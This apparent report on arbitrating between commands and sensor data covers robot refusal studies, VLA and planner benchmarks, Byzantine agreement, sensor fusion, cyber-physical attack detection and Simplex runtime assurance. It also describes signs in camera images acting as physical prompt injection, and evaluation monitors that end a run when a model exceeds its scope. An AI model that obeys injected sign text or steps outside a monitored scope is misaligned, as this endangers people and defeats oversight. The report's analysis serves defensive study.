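Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If a model finds a working connection, the claim is false, and the model has to guess what the developer would have wanted. The instruction would still apply, and the working connection would give the model a reason to stop and report the fault.

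The experiments support this advice, since an explicit prohibition stopped Claude Opus 4.7 completely. But the fading reminders suggest that a well-phrased limit will not be enough on its own during a long run. Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that each exercise has a solution, check that the environment is isolated before every evaluation, and use a monitor that is given the permitted scope and ends the run if the model goes outside it. Language models that control robots need the same kind of limits, but a robot's mistakes may be impossible to undo.

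## Do robots check spoken commands against what they see?

Engineers can make a robot check spoken commands by writing rules that compare each command with the sensor readings, or by training a model on examples and testing whether it learns to refuse. Written rules have worked in small demonstrations, though a speaker can override them verbally. Trained models handle a much wider range of commands, but they seldom refuse ones that conflict with what the robot sees.

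### A robot at the edge of a table

*Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) describes a small humanoid robot standing near the edge of a table. A person tells it to walk forward. Its sonar detects no surface ahead, so it refuses and gives that reason. The person repeats the command, and the robot objects that walking is unsafe. The person then promises to catch it and gives the command again, and the robot walks forward.

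The program accepts a command only if five conditions hold. The robot must know how to do the task, be physically able to do it, be free to do it now, be obliged to obey this speaker because of their roles, and break no norm by obeying. The last condition stops the robot at the table edge. One rule classifies any action that might harm someone, including the robot, as unsafe. Another rule predicts harm when there is no support ahead, but it allows exceptions, and the promise counts as one.

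The robot based its second refusal on the stored result of the first sonar reading. If someone had pushed another table against the edge in the meantime, the robot would apparently still have refused, which would have been a false override.

Briggs and Scheutz do not describe any check on the promise "I will catch you." If it is false, the robot falls even though its sonar was right. The promise removes a protection, as the remote assistant's "No" did in Austin, so it needs more support than an ordinary remark. The robot cannot verify that the person will catch it, but it can check whether anyone is able to. If its camera shows nobody within reach, or a person with both hands full, it should keep refusing.

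A person who sincerely promises to catch a robot may still fail, so whether the robot steps off a ledge should also depend on who would get hurt. An owner may reasonably risk their own robot, but a robot carrying a child should not step off because of such a promise.

*Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications* (Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams, 2022), a later paper from the same laboratory, separates the questions more clearly. According to the paper, a robot has to determine whether the speaker is authorized, and also whether the robot can and should do the task. This matches the distinction between a command's authority and the information in it.

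Briggs, Williams and colleagues argue in *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* that a robot's objection to a harmful command helps whether the command is mistaken or malicious. It alerts a person who has misunderstood the situation, and it may protect the robot's owner from a person who means harm. They also describe an experiment in which people told a robot to knock down a tower of cans it had just built. The robot protested, but obeyed after three repeated requests. Repetition is evidence that the person means the command, but not that the command is safe, so it is reasonable for a robot to give in over a tower of cans but not when obeying would take it off the edge of a table.

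### Models with no separate check

Written rules cover only the hazards that engineers thought of, and a household robot would need many such rules. A *vision-language-action model* learns from recorded demonstrations instead. It takes in camera images, the position of the robot's arm and a command in words, and outputs the next few movements of the arm and gripper. After the robot makes those movements, the process repeats with new camera images.

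A typical vision-language-action model has no separate step that decides whether to obey a command, so an engineer can't find a rule in it like the one that stopped the robot at the table edge. It also can't object in words, because its only output is movement. At most, it can hold the arm still.

### Failing a task without refusing it

Most tests of these models use commands that make sense. Hou, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ConflictVLA-Bench*, tested eight models on commands that contradict themselves, name an object that isn't there, assume a false spatial relation, or ask for something physically impossible. They altered the commands in 40 ordinary tasks to create 1,413 such conflicts, and ran all the tests in LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm handles household objects. Each conflict appears once on its own and once with an added instruction to check the premises first, for a total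 of 2,826 tasks.

Each run with a false premise has a matching run in which the same model starts from the same position with a valid command. Without the matching run, a tester could not tell whether a robot that failed had refused the task or was bad at it.

| Model | Completed the original task, valid command | Completed the original task, false premise | Approach to the object when only the false-premise run failed |
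|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 79% | 23% | 69% of normal |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98% | 71% | 64% |
| π0 | 93% | 58% | 69% |
| π0-FAST | 83% | 45% | 74% |
| π0.5 | 95% | 77% | 59% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 92% | 63% | 68% |
| VLA-JEPA | 99% | 69% | 67% |
| UniVLA | 84% | 60% | 70% |

Every model completed the original task less often when the premise was false, but the last column suggests that caution was not the reason. It covers only cases in which the model succeeded with the valid command and failed with the false one, and it compares how much closer the gripper got to the object in the two runs. A robot that refused by holding still would score zero. These models averaged between 59% and 74%, and their movements were only 13% to 37% weaker than normal.

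Hou and colleagues use the term *Failed Persistence* for runs in which the robot keeps pursuing the task but fails at it, for example because it misses its grip. A tester who counts only completed tasks would record such a run as harmless, although the arm may have knocked something over. The scores varied widely from run to run, so some of the failures may have been closer to real refusals.

The researchers also compared the first 20 actions of each pair and found that the paths were similar. This evidence is weaker, because a robot that barely moved might also score well over so few actions. The lowest average score for any model was about 0.65, which their formula gives when the paths are about 4 centimeters apart.

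Telling the models to check the premises did not reliably help. No model changed in the intended direction on all four measures. With the instruction, π0-FAST's completion rate fell by 21 percentage points on commands with false premises, but it also fell by 39 points on valid commands. OpenVLA's rate fell by 5 points on false premises and 20 on valid commands. The extra text seems to have disrupted both models generally instead of making them more selective about which commands they carried out.

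Completing the original task is sometimes reasonable. If someone asks for the bowl to the left of the plate, and the only bowl is on the right, they probably want that bowl. A person would hand it over and mention the difference, but a model that outputs only movement can't, so the speaker may never learn that the premise was false.

### Following the scene instead of the words

The models may also have kept completing the original task because the command had little effect on their actions. A robot that picks up the usual object when the command names a missing one is doing what it normally does in that scene, rather than obeying a false command.

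*LangForce* (2026) describes a model trained on camera images alone, without commands. On 24 tasks in the RoboCasa simulator, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a version that received the commands. The test scenes were so similar to the training scenes that the model could usually infer the task from the image.

A high score in familiar scenes is poor evidence that a robot follows commands. A better test is to give the robot a different but feasible command in the same scene, as the LIBERO-CF benchmark does. The ICBench benchmark tests whether a model carries on with the task the scene suggests when the command contradicts the scene. Hou and colleagues cite both.

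The two failures look the same to an observer, because the arm reaches for the usual object in both, but they need different remedies. A model that uses the command but never checks it against what the robot sees might learn to do so from examples of refusal. A model that ignores the command must first learn to use it, since it can't otherwise detect a conflict. Such a model may also ignore "stop", so a spoken stop command should go to separate software that can halt the arm without relying on the model.

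### Planners that seldom decline

Some robots use a vision-language model as a planner. The model takes an image and a command and produces a plan in words, which other software turns into movement. Unlike the models in ConflictVLA-Bench, a planner can output a refusal or a question.

In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) tested six such models on 6,069 instructions about 1,250 real photographs. The models answered in text, without moving a robot. They should have declined every instruction or asked for clarification, because each one named a missing object, fitted several objects equally well, or required a sense the robot lacked, such as smell. One model listed the contents of each photograph, and fixed rules then generated the conflicts, so an instruction could be wrongly labeled impossible if that model overlooked an object.

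Gemini 2.5 Flash declined most often, in 39% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined in 26%, GPT-5.4 in 13% and Qwen 3.5 27B in 9%. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google built for robots, declined in only 16.5%. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

How often the models declined an instruction depended heavily on the kind of conflict. On average, they declined 41% of instructions that named a missing object but less than 3% of those that could refer to several objects. GPT-5.4's most common error was to pick one possible target without asking. When an instruction assumed a false state, such as "turn off the monitor" when it was already off, the models declined about 12% of the time. Some of these errors would do little harm, since a robot that tries to turn off a monitor that is already off may only waste time. More reasoning did not help GPT-5.4 Mini,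 which declined 14% of instructions with no extra reasoning and 10% at the highest setting.

Yeke and colleagues improved the results of two planners with a prompt that explained when to decline and gave examples. On a sample of 1,000 instructions, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6's score rose from 18% to 94%, and GPT-5.4 Mini's from 15% to 89%. The premise-check prompt in ConflictVLA-Bench had no such effect, perhaps because planners keep more of a language model's ability to follow written instructions than the models tested there. However, Yeke and colleagues' sample contained no valid instructions, so a planner that declined everything would have scored 100%. Their prompt may also cause planners to wrongly override many valid commands.

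### Searching before answering

A planner with a photograph can judge the scene at once, but a robot sent to another room has to search before it can conclude that an object is missing. This situation is probably common, because people often misremember where things are. *VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which people misremembered about once in seven attempts.

One benchmark uses simulated versions of real buildings. It pairs each valid command with one that names a plausible object missing from the room. For example, in a laundry room with no stool, "turn off the exhaust fan" becomes "sit on the stool". The robot has to reach the right room, look around and report whether the object is there. The main test has 718 such pairs in ten buildings not used in training.

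The most accurate system, which the researchers built themselves, reached the right room in 63% of runs. In 41% of runs, it also gave the right answer. So once in the right room, it answered correctly about two-thirds of the time, compared with about half for guessing.

Su and colleagues also examined why a version of their system wrongly reported that an object was missing. In 56% of these errors, the robot had never reached the right room. In 31% it had trouble recognizing the object, and in 13% it searched badly. They do not report how often such errors occurred. A robot's report that there is no plate in the kitchen is weak evidence if the robot never reached the kitchen, so it should also report which rooms it searched.

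### What refusal training costs

In *RationalVLA*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a robot model to refuse defective instructions. They wrote 14,412 of these, which named missing objects, asked for impossible or dangerous actions, or made no sense. A vision-language model reads the command, looks at the scene, and outputs a signal to act or to reject. A second model controls the arm and stops if it receives a rejection.

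The main test ran in a simulator. The robot received one defective command followed by five valid ones in unfamiliar wording, and its score was the number of valid tasks it completed in a row. The researchers also tested the systems on valid commands alone, so the effect of the defective command can be estimated.

| System | Tasks completed, valid commands only | Tasks completed after a defective command | Loss |
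|---|---|---|---|
| Arm-control model alone | 1.42 | 0.88 | 38% |
| Arm-control model with GPT-4o as a separate checker | 1.42 | 1.30 | 8% |
| RationalVLA | 2.48 | 2.26 | 9% |

RationalVLA completed the most tasks, but the separate checker limited the loss just as well, so most of RationalVLA's advantage seems to come from understanding unfamiliar wording, not from better refusals. The losses are rough estimates because they include both the disruption from the defective command and any wrongful refusals of valid commands.

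Song and colleagues do not separately report how often RationalVLA refused valid commands. On valid commands in familiar wording, it completed 3.53 tasks, slightly more than the 3.35 completed by the arm-control model alone. This suggests that it seldom refused valid commands, though its better grasp of language could have raised its score enough to hide a few wrong refusals.

The RationalVLA paper also reports trials on a real robot arm, the only physical test of a trained model among these studies. Each trial gave a defective command, such as "lift the watermelon" when there was no watermelon, and then a valid one. RationalVLA succeeded in 80% of trials, compared with 8% for the version that used GPT-4o as a checker. But that version also succeeded in only 17% of trials with a single valid command in unfamiliar wording, so most of the gap has little to do with refusing defective commands.

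In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure more clearly how much refusal training reduces success on permitted tasks. Working in the LIBERO simulator, they trained models to refuse one prohibited task while still doing the others. In two groups of tasks, success on the permitted ones fell from 99.2% to 96.9% and from 94.2% to 93.1%. A model trained only on refusals completed none of the permitted tasks. Refusal training can therefore have little effect on permitted tasks, but only if it includes enough commands that the robot should obey. These models learned to refuse a particular task, which is easier than detecting a false premise in any command.

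### Stopping partway

A premise can also become false after the robot has started. Liu and colleagues tested this by letting an ordinary model begin a prohibited task and then handing control to a model trained not to do it. Some of the trained models never turned on a stove when they controlled the arm from the start, but turned it on every time when they took over halfway.

Other models left the task unfinished but dropped the bottle the robot was holding. Liu and colleagues therefore used examples from every stage of the task to train their own model to stop moving and keep its grip. After a takeover, it dropped nothing and completed the prohibited task in 1.3% of runs, compared with 99.7% for the original model.

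The safe state here is staying still, and the researchers used the method only on tasks where they had first confirmed that this was acceptable. It would not suit a robot that is holding a pan over a flame or supporting a person who is standing up. For such tasks, designers would have to teach the robot a different way to stop, such as putting the pan down first.

### Written signs

A robot's camera also picks up written words, and a model that can read them may treat a sign as a command. This is a physical form of prompt injection. Text in a camera image should rank as low as tool outputs do for an AI agent, because the robot cannot verify who wrote a sign, and the writing may be out of date or meant for someone else.

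But a robot should not ignore signs. "Wet floor" is useful evidence about the floor, and "Staff only" is evidence of what the building's owner wants. As with a police officer's gesture, the robot can act on weaker evidence when the sign is restrictive. If a hospital cart stops at a handwritten "Do not enter" sign and asks staff whether to go on, it loses a few minutes. A sign that reads "Door unlocked, carts may enter" would remove a protection, so the cart should confirm it with someone authorized to let it in.

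## What can any rule guarantee when both channels may be corrupted?

The hospital cart can ask the staff about a doubtful sign, but their answer may also be wrong. When both the command and the observation may be corrupted, no precedence rule can be right every time. The freight-yard case, in which the truck's sensor raises an alarm while its operator says "clear", is enough to prove this.

Two worlds can produce these inputs. In the *hazard world*, a worker is on the crossing, the sensor is right and the command is corrupted. In the *clear world*, the crossing is empty, the sensor is corrupted and the command is right. Because the inputs are the same, a fixed rule makes the truck do the same thing in both worlds. If the rule puts the command first, the truck hits the worker in the hazard world, which is a missed override. If it puts the sensor first, the truck stops at an empty crossing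 in the clear world, which is a false override. The designer can choose which error to allow but can't rule out both with a fixed rule.

Randomizing does not remove the problem. Suppose the truck stops with probability r. It then hits the worker with probability 1 − r if the hazard is real and stops needlessly with probability r if the path is clear, so the two error probabilities always add up to 1. Count a needless stop as a loss of 1 and a collision as a loss of 1,000. A truck that always stops has a worst-case loss of 1, while a truck that stops 1,000 times out of 1,001 has an expected loss of about 0.999 in either case. Few designers would let a truck drive at a worker once in 1,001 alarms to reduce the worst-case expected loss by about 0.001.

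More inputs help only if most of them are sound. *Resilient Detection in the Presence of Integrity Attacks* (Mo, Hespanha and Sinopoli, 2014) considers an arbiter that must decide between two states, such as "hazard" and "clear". An attacker who knows the true state can change some of the arbiter's measurements. If the attacker can change at least half, the rule with the lowest worst-case error rate ignores every measurement and relies on how likely each state was beforehand.

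Either of the truck's two inputs may be corrupted, which is exactly half of them. Since 10% of approaches have a hazard, far above the yard's threshold of 0.1%, a truck designed for this worst case would never cross. In the earlier calculation, the truck could cross when the sensor reported no hazard and the operator said "clear", but only because the error rates were assumed to be known and fairly low. No designer can assume that about an attacker.

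### Four ways out

The proof holds because the inputs are the same in both worlds and no single action is right in both. A designer can avoid its conclusion only by changing one of these conditions.

Another source, such as a camera on a mast, can make the inputs differ by showing a worker in the hazard world and an empty crossing in the clear world. This helps only if whatever corrupted the sensor or the command has not also corrupted the camera.

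The system can also act and check whether the sensor responds as expected. Suppose the waterworks gauge reads almost full, while the command to fill the tank implies that it is nearly empty. The controller can open the inlet for a few seconds. The reading should rise slightly if the gauge works, and will not change if it is stuck. The test has to be harmless whether the gauge or the command is right, so even an almost full tank must have room for the added water.

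Waiting may let the system tell the possible situations apart without any test, because a worker eventually walks out from behind a container and glare on a lens moves with the sun. But the corruption may last as long as the wait, and waiting on a highway can be dangerous.

If the inputs stay the same, the designer can still look for an action that is acceptable in both worlds. A drone that can't tell whether a person is standing on the marked spot can land on another spot that is clearly empty. In *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, Marzullo (1990) gives the example of a relief valve that should be open exactly when the pressure exceeds a limit. A controller that knows only a range for the pressure can't guarantee this. His solution is to open the valve if any pressure in the range exceeds the limit, and to accept that it will sometimes be open needlessly. If adding a catalyst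 is safe only above a minimum pressure, the controller can add it only when every pressure in the range exceeds that minimum. Both rules permit the riskier choice only if it would be safe in every plausible state.

### Combining sensors that report ranges

A designer who combines several sources needs to know how many can be wrong before the answer becomes useless. Marzullo worked this out for sensors that report a range, such as "68% to 72% full". A sensor is correct if its range contains the true value. If at most f of n sensors are wrong, at least n − f ranges contain the true value, so a value in fewer than n − f ranges cannot be the true one. Marzullo's method returns the range from the lowest to the highest value that lies in at least n − f ranges.

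Suppose three gauges report a level of 68–72%, 70–74% and 85–89%, and at most one is wrong. The true level must then lie in at least two of the ranges, so it is between 70% and 72%. The third gauge must be wrong, because its range includes none of those values.

Now suppose there is only one gauge, which reads 95–100%, and a command that implies a level of 0–10%. If either may be wrong, a possible value needs to lie in only one of the two ranges, so the result, which spans all such values, is 0–100%. This range contains the true level but gives the controller no information, as in the two-worlds proof.

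If fewer than half the sensors are wrong, the combined range is never wider than the widest range reported, but that range may come from a faulty sensor. For example, if two correct gauges report 60–70% and 70–80%, and a faulty one reports 0–100%, the combined range is 60–80%, twice as wide as either correct range. To keep the combined range no wider than a correct one, the total number of sensors must be more than three times the number of faulty ones, so one faulty sensor requires at least four in total and two require at least seven. If faulty sensors always reveal themselves, for example by going silent, a single working one is enough.

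In *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, Rushby (2002) used a computer proof checker to confirm that the range Marzullo's method produces always contains the true value. Rushby generally prefers a later method by Schmid and Schossmaier, because a small change in the readings changes its output only slightly, while Marzullo's result can jump. For example, given ranges of 60–70%, 70–80% and 65–66%, and assuming at most one of them is wrong, Marzullo's method produces 65–70%. If the second range moves up by 0.1 percentage points, the result shrinks to 65–66%.

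The guarantee depends on f, the assumed maximum number of faulty gauges, which the readings can't confirm. If one technician has miscalibrated two of three gauges in the same direction, the method will return the wrong range and identify the good gauge as faulty.

### Getting several computers to agree

Voting and interval fusion both assume that every computer works from the same readings. A faulty source can break this assumption by sending different values to different computers. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this as a story about an army. A commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and any of them may be a traitor, including the commander. The loyal lieutenants must all follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the commander's order.

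If one of three participants may be a traitor and messages are unsigned, no rule can guarantee both that loyal lieutenants act alike and that they obey a loyal commander. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 reports that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 can't tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders. Because the commander may be loyal, Lieutenant 1 has to attack. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to obey an order from the commander to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

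A fourth participant solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants passes the order they received to the other two, then follows the majority. If one lieutenant lies, the other two each hold two true copies and one false one, so both follow the true order. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants hold the same three orders and reach the same decision.

In general, tolerating m traitors takes 3m + 1 participants. If six participants could tolerate two traitors, then three could tolerate one by each acting as two of the six, but it is impossible for three to tolerate one. Lamport and colleagues proved that the number stays the same even if the requirement is loosened to let loyal lieutenants attack up to ten minutes apart. The solution also assumes that messages arrive unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent each one, and that missing messages can be detected.

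Signatures make agreement much easier. If nobody can forge or alter a loyal participant's message, Lieutenant 2 can't invent an order to retreat. If a commander signs two different orders, the signed copies prove it. The lieutenants exchange them, see the same two orders and apply the same default, such as retreating. This works with any number of traitors, provided the loyal participants can reach one another.

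But a commander can still sign a false order. If he sends the same one to every lieutenant, they find no contradiction and all obey it, and both required conditions hold. Lamport and colleagues point out that a solution guarantees only that all the processors use the same input, which may still be meaningless, so an important input needs to come from several separate devices.

### Working out the state of a moving system

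A machine's readings also have to fit the way it moves, which gives a designer another way to expose a corrupted sensor. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, studied systems that follow the equations

x(t + 1) = Ax(t)
y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t)

Here x is the system's state, such as its position and speed, and y is the list of sensor readings. A describes how the state changes from one moment to the next, and C describes what each sensor measures. The corruption e is zero for any sensor that isn't attacked and can take any value for one that is. At most q sensors are attacked. The attacked sensors stay the same over time, but nobody knows which they are.

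Fawzi and colleagues proved that the true state can be recovered if and only if it stays *observable* after the removal of any 2q sensors, meaning that the remaining sensors' readings still determine it. To see why the number is 2q, suppose the sensors outside some set of 2q give the same readings in state a as in state b. If one group of q sensors in the set reports as if the state were a, and the other group as if it were b, then either group could be the corrupted one, because the readings are the same in both cases, as in the two-worlds proof.

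Suppose the truck moves at a constant speed and has three position sensors, one of which may be corrupted. If any two are removed, the remaining one still gives the position, and two successive readings give the speed, so the truck can recover its state. With two position sensors and two speedometers instead, the truck has more sensors but can no longer tolerate a corrupted one, because speedometers don't measure position. If one position sensor always reads 10 meters ahead of the other, the speedometer readings are consistent with both, so the truck can't determine which is correct.

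No system of this kind can tolerate corruption in half its sensors or more. Once each sensor has supplied as many readings as there are numbers in the state (two for the truck), further readings don't increase the number of corrupted sensors the system can tolerate. This result assumes no random noise and a *linear* system, in which the effects of separate causes add up.

Finding the smallest set of corrupted sensors that explains the readings is NP-hard, so Fawzi and colleagues also tested a faster method on a model power network with 35 sensors. They ran 200 simulations for each number of corrupted sensors. The method recovered the state every time with up to four corrupted, and more than 90% of the time with up to 12. But they never corrupted the one sensor that measured a generator's rotor angle, because the others can't determine the state without it. Under the strict condition, the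 network isn't guaranteed to tolerate even one corrupted sensor if it might be that one, so protecting it would help more than adding several others.

The table gives the smallest number of sources that each guarantee requires.

| Guarantee | One corrupted | Two corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Fused range no wider than the widest range reported | 3 | 5 |
| Fused range no wider than a correct sensor's range | 4 | 7 |
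| Agreement with unsigned messages | 4 | 7 |
| Agreement with signed messages | 3 | 4 |
| Exact state of a moving system | At least 3 | At least 5 |

### When commands and readings are wrong together

In the cases so far, a corrupted input contradicted a sound one. It is worse when the command and the readings are both false but agree with each other. Control engineers study this problem in controllers that send commands to equipment such as valves. The controller records the commands it sends and the readings it receives, but a command may change before it reaches the equipment, and a reading may change before it reaches the controller.

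Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, worked out when a monitor can't detect this. An attack u is undetectable exactly when

y(x₁, u, t) = y(x₂, 0, t) at every time t.

The left side is the series of readings from a system that starts in state x₁ under attack. The right side is the series from a system that starts in some state x₂ with no attack. If the two series match, the readings could have come from a system that was not under attack.

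For example, a controller commands a tank's drain valve to stay shut, but a corrupted command opens it, and the level falls by 2 centimeters a minute. If corruption also adds 2 centimeters a minute to the gauge reading, the reading stays steady, as the controller expects. Operators at Natanz were in this position during the Stuxnet attack.

Some false commands do not show up in the sensor readings even when every sensor works correctly. Suppose two tanks stand on one scale, which is the only sensor. A false command to pump water from one tank to the other does not change the total weight, although one tank may overflow. Engineers can find such blind spots from the plant's equations before building it, and a level gauge in either tank would remove this one.

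A monitor also has to compare readings over time. If it checks only whether simultaneous readings are consistent, it can't detect a false command, because a tank may be at any level at a given moment. A monitor that also models the flow can detect that the level is falling while the valve is supposedly shut.

Identifying the corrupted part is harder than detecting that something is wrong. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that a monitor may be unable to identify k corrupted parts whenever some set of up to 2k parts could be corrupted without detection. That is why the redesigned 737 MAX can't tell which of its two sensors is wrong, because equal errors in both would go undetected when it compares them.

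Authentication does not prevent any of this if the sender is authorized. Pasqualetti and colleagues cite the 2000 attack on a sewage control system in Maroochy Shire, Australia, as the work of an insider. According to Fawzi and colleagues, the attack flooded a hotel's grounds, a park and a river with a million liters of sewage.

The result assumes a linear system and attackers who know everything about it, so it describes the worst case. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) distinguishes attacks that escape one type of detector from attacks that no detector could find. A better detector can catch the first kind, but the designer has to change the plant to counter the second, by adding a sensor or protecting a channel. The paper also identifies attacks that have no effect on the system, which a designer can ignore.

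### Probing signals

A controller can test its channels by adding a small, unpredictable signal to its commands and checking whether the sensor readings respond. For example, it might vary a pump's speed by 1% in a random pattern. This works well against a *replay*, in which the controller receives old readings from a normal day. Those readings don't contain today's pattern, so the controller can detect that they are false.

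The method fails when corruption of the sensor readings cancels the visible effect of a false command. Suppose the probe should raise the tank's level by 1 centimeter, but a false command lowers it by 2, so the true level falls by 1 centimeter. If the attacker also adds 2 centimeters to the gauge reading, the reading rises by 1 centimeter, just as it would without an attack. The attacker does not need to know about the probe, because the change to the reading depends only on the false command. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that adding a probing signal to a linear system never changes whether an undetectable attack exists.

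In practice, probing is more useful than this suggests, because few attackers have an exact model of the plant, and an error in their model would leave a mismatch. Real plants are also not perfectly linear. Random noise helps the attacker, since small changes can pass for ordinary variation. A stronger probe is easier to detect above the noise but disturbs the process more.

A probe is most valuable when its result comes back by a separate route. If the waterworks controller opens the inlet and a worker at the tank watches the water rise, a corrupted gauge can't hide the result. Most of the evidence then comes from the worker's independent observation, which the probe makes more informative by giving the worker a particular change to look for.

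### Which channels have to stay secure

Fawzi and colleagues extended their result to systems in which both commands and sensors are corrupted. For almost all linear systems, a monitor can still recover the state if the total number of corrupted commands and sensors is less than half the number of sensors. "Almost all" is meant in the mathematical sense, so real systems can be exceptions, as the power network is. Even if the monitor recovers the state, there is in general no way to guarantee that the system stays stable when the commands to its equipment are corrupted.

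Research on joint corruption is less advanced than research on corrupted sensors alone. The review *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) focuses mostly on sensors when it discusses attacks. For joint corruption, it says that existing techniques can identify the corrupted channels when there are few of them, but that recovering the state requires further conditions, which it takes from Showkatbakhsh and colleagues.

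*A Dynamic Coding Scheme to Prevent Covert Cyber-Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Taheri, Khorasani and Meskin, 2025) shows which channels an attacker must control to hide a false command. An attacker who controls a set of commands can hide every possible change to them only if every sensor those commands affect is also corrupted. The paper's example has two separate variables, such as the temperatures of two rooms, each with its own heater and thermometer. If both heaters' commands and the first thermometer are corrupted, a change to the second heater will show up on the second thermometer, but a change to the first heater alone stays hidden. An uncorrupted sensor therefore protects only against false commands that affect its readings.

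Taheri and colleagues also propose a defense. The control center encodes its commands, and a decoder at the plant restores them, so normal operation is unaffected. Under certain conditions, only one command channel and two sensor channels need to be secure to prevent an attacker from hiding a false command, even if the attacker fully knows the code. Their proofs leave out noise, though they included it in a simulated test on a flight control system. The guarantee covers only tampering between the control center and the plant. It doesn't protect against a deceived operator entering the wrong command, because the system would encode and decode that command as usual.

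When so many sensors are corrupted that the readings fit more than one state, a controller can look for an action that is safe in all the possible states. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) describes a fast way to find these states. The method keeps every state with enough sensor support to be possible, rather than only the one that most sensors support, because an attacker may have fabricated that one.

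The truck with two position sensors and two speedometers could use this approach. If one position sensor puts the stop line 40 meters ahead and the other puts it 50 meters ahead, the truck should stop within 40 meters. It will then stop either at the line or 10 meters short of it, without having to determine which sensor was wrong. On a busy highway, stopping 10 meters short might leave the truck's rear in a traffic lane, and there may be no action that is safe in both states.

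## Which arbitration designs hold up best?

The truck on the busy highway must act even when no action is safe in every possible state, and its designer must choose the precedence rule in advance. A design that copes well with a bad command may fail completely with a bad sensor, so a fair comparison has to cover a corrupted command, corrupted sensors, and both at once.

### One source always wins

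The simplest rule is that the machine always obeys the command. If a dispatcher orders a delivery drone to land, it lands, whatever its camera detects. False camera images then do no harm, but the drone also carries out every dangerous command. The rule suits machines that can do little damage, such as a robot vacuum whose owner tells it to vacuum a floor that its dust sensor has classified as clean.

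If the sensor always wins, a mistaken order to land on a person has no effect, but the drone will still land on a person its camera has missed. It will do so even if a customer phones to say that a child is hiding under the hedge and the dispatcher orders the drone to abandon the landing. If both the command and the sensor reading are corrupted, the drone acts on a wrong input under either rule.

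A fixed priority list, like the one airline crews follow, extends this idea to more than two sources. It works well while its top source is reliable, but a false reading from that source overrides every source below it.

A priority list can also break one limit unnecessarily to protect another. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an aircraft system that responds to the most critical danger first, as a pilot would. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace, the system avoids the ground and may cross the boundary. An integrated system could look for a maneuver that respects both limits, but would take much more time and money to develop.

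### Simplex

The *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered in the 1990s, lets a machine use a controller that nobody can fully verify. This complex controller, which may be a neural network or a person, proposes each command. A much simpler controller can do only something basic, such as brake, but engineers can prove that it works. A decision module chooses between the two. Engineers call this general approach *runtime assurance*, and Auto GCAS is an example in which the pilot acts as the complex controller.

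ASTM F3269, a standard for runtime assurance on drones, builds on this architecture. It allows several recovery functions, such as one for avoiding other aircraft and one for avoiding the ground, so the decision module may need its own priority list.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the two terms on which the switching condition depends. A state is *admissible* if it breaks no safety limit, and *recoverable* if the simple controller can keep the machine within its limits from that state onward. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, whose state is admissible because it has not hit the wall, but not recoverable.

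Suppose the freight-yard truck is moving at 10 meters per second toward a parked container. Its brakes take off 5 meters per second every second, so it needs 10 meters to stop. The complex controller proposes to hold the speed. Every tenth of a second, the decision module does the following:

1. It reads the current state from the sensors. The truck is 11.8 meters from the container.
2. It predicts the state after one more tenth of a second under the proposed command. The truck will be 10.8 meters away.
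3. It checks whether the simple controller could still stop the truck from there. Stopping takes 10 meters, so it could.
4. It lets the command through. If the check had failed, the simple controller would have taken over at once.

At the next check the truck is 10.8 meters from the container, and holding its speed would leave only 9.8 meters. The simple controller brakes, and the truck stops 0.8 meters away.

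This provably works because the truck starts in a recoverable state and the module accepts only commands that lead to another recoverable state. If the module rejects a command, the truck is still in a recoverable state, so braking works. This holds regardless of who sent the command or why. According to *S3A* (2012), the machine stays safe even if malicious software infects the complex controller, provided that the simple controller and the decision module are correct. One version runs those two parts on a separate chip to protect them.

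Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, proved that engineers don't have to verify the backup controller in advance if the software checks the controller's output while the machine is running. Hobbs and colleagues explain that this works because the software computes a complete escape path before each step, and if it can't find a new safe one, the machine follows the last path that passed the check.

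### When the state estimate is false

Every step of the switching condition depends on the first one. Suppose the truck's distance sensor reads 5 meters too long. When the truck is 10.8 meters from the container, the sensor reads 15.8 meters, and the decision module lets the truck continue. The simple controller brakes only when the reading falls to 10.8 meters, with the truck actually 5.8 meters away. The truck hits the container at about 6.5 meters per second, although both controllers and the decision module worked as designed.

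*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects a machine only from faults in the complex controller. Newer versions often have the same limit. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), by Bansal, Yeghiazaryan, Sha and colleagues, lists "No Sensor Failure" among its assumptions. In its simulations, the driving software missed an obstacle in the car's lane. The car collided in all ten runs without a safety layer. With one, it never collided, but it never finished its route because each run ended when it braked to a full stop.

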